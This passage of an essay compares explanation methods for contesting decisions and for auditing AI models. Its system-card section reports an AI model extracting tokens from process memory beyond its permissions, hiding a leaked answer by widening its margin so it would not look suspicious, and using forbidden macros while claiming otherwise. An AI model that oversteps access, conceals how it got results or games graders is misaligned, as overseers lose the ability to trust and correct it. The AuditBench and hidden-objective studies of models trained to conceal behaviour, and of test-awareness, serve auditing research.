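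Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different result. Someone who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan accepts that the refusal was right. Someone who contests it thinks the lender made a mistake. A lender of the type they describe refuses an applicant if

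p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data it holds about her, p̂ is its model's estimate of the probability that she won't repay, and τ is the risk it will accept. The model may be wrong, the data may be wrong, or the data may leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues name a type of evidence for each case, which the applicant at (3, 1) could use as follows.

1. *Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender could have used a model that adds the two figures and refuses anyone above 4.5, and that this model predicts repayment just as well. It would give her a score of 4 and approve the loan. Her refusal would then depend on an arbitrary choice between models.
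2. *Incorrect feature values* are errors in her file. She can show that one of the three missed payments arrived on time, which reduces her score to 2.
3. *Neglected overruling evidence* is a fact that the model didn't consider. For example, she may have missed the payments during a stay in hospital and now have a guarantor.

Standard explanations give a refused applicant less help. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. That may well be a mistake, but it shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to her, and the lender can reply that refusing her was still correct. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about counterfactuals.

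This criticism may slightly undervalue counterfactuals. Suppose a rejected loan applicant is told, "With two missed payments, you would have received the loan." This doesn't prove that the lender has miscounted her missed payments, but it tells her which entry to check. To show a mistake, she would then need the entry itself and her bank statement. An analysis of the network's circuits would add nothing, because the error is in the input. To show that equally good models disagree about her, she would need the results of other models, which an explanation of this one doesn't include.

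### Searching for a hidden objective

The people who analyse a network's internals are mostly engineers and researchers, and their main practical aim is to find dangerous behaviour. In 2025, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective, and three of them found the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this model had learned to exploit faults in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this.

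That is a good result, but one exercise with four teams can't show which tools made the difference. Anthropic later gave an AI agent the same problem, with tools for chatting to the model, reading its internal features and analysing data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent solved it in 13 per cent of runs, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

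In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools directly. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model by chatting with it, and in most runs also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

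| Extra tool | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, many times | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of the model's answers, many times | 51.6% |
| Strengthen a direction for honesty inside the model | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a helper model writes a large variety of prompts and the investigator reads the responses, without looking inside the model being studied. Tools that read or change internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but on harder models they made little difference or made results worse. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

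Tools that use a model's internals sometimes helped more in individual cases. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to particular laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16, but two of the tools that use only outputs led to success in 15 of 16.

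Part of the problem was the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder listed features for the format of competition problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a human expert or a stronger agent might have made better use of the hint. The behaviours had also been artificially added to an ordinary model, and researchers can't be sure that the same tools would work on a fault that arose during normal training.

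Simple methods work quite well when a model isn't concealing its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had one person audit five models with the help of an automated auditing agent. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. The auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

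### Risky and dishonest actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has also used internal features to study misbehaviour that nobody introduced deliberately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for computer security work, describes several cases, nearly all from early versions of the model.

In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the password-like token it needed, and the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the computer for tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active during the search and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

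An engineer trying to fix this might not know whether weakening the feature would help or would remove the model's caution. When the researchers weakened it, the model didn't consider searching the memory and attempted the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but this time because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderately strengthening a feature of this type made the bad behaviour more common, and strengthening it further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is bad.

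The label "unsafe code" was correct, but an engineer could not have used it to tell whether to strengthen or suppress the direction. Other directions had effects that few people would have guessed. Strengthening directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Engineers can learn about these effects only by running the experiment. A forum post, *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, describes a similar problem in another experiment, where a probe predicted cheating but suppressing the same direction didn't reduce it.

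In another case, the model was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active at that point, which suggests the access was accidental. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. An activation verbaliser described the model's internal values as "I now know the true value is 0.917". The model submitted the number without mentioning the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspicious.

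Someone who read the transcript would have caught this, because the model also wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The readout mainly helps to distinguish the accident from the cover-up. It adds more when the transcript leaves something out. When a user told the model not to use macros (small automated scripts), it used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its code. The model never mentioned being graded in its written reasoning, while the verbaliser described a trick to mislead whoever checked the work. But the researchers didn't test whether thoughts of a grader caused the trick, and Anthropic acknowledges that verbalisers can invent details.

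### Transcripts, searches and probes

Even researchers at Anthropic relied on simpler methods for much of this work. Automated monitoring of transcripts found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million of the model's coding sessions, and researchers then examined internal values in particular cases. They had trouble tracing an increase in some misbehaviour during training to particular features, but searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour sometimes led straight to examples that had rewarded it.

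Linear probes have a mixed record. At Google DeepMind, a probe detected harmful prompts better than autoencoder features did. Anthropic built a probe to detect whether Mythos Preview was treating a conversation as a test, but its output was noisy and only weakly related to the verbaliser's answers. Nobody knows whether the model was in fact treating those conversations as tests, so the mismatch doesn't show which tool was wrong.

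In Anthropic's safety tests, the verbaliser found signs in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns that it took the situation for a test. Engineers could not have learned this from transcripts alone, because the text mostly didn't mention it. The figure was about 0.3 per cent in ordinary coding work at the company, so the verbaliser wasn't finding such signs everywhere. If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, the results would be misleading. The researchers therefore weakened directions associated with this suspicion in an early version of the model and ran the tests again, which let them estimate how far the original results had depended on it. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mainly through helping people with harmful requests, but stayed below the rate of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

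### Which account suits which purpose

The most direct evidence that explanations can lead to scientific insight is still the small study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

| Purpose | Account that the evidence favours | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The data the system used, with a counterfactual to show which entries matter | Legal and philosophical argument, no trials |
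| Catching an error | A warning that the case is unusual, after the person has made their own judgement | Randomised experiments with laypeople |
| Auditing a model | Transcripts from many varied prompts, then internal values for what the text leaves out | Models with planted behaviours, and one company's case studies |
| Scientific insight | Concepts from inside the network, tested on new cases | One small study of chess players |
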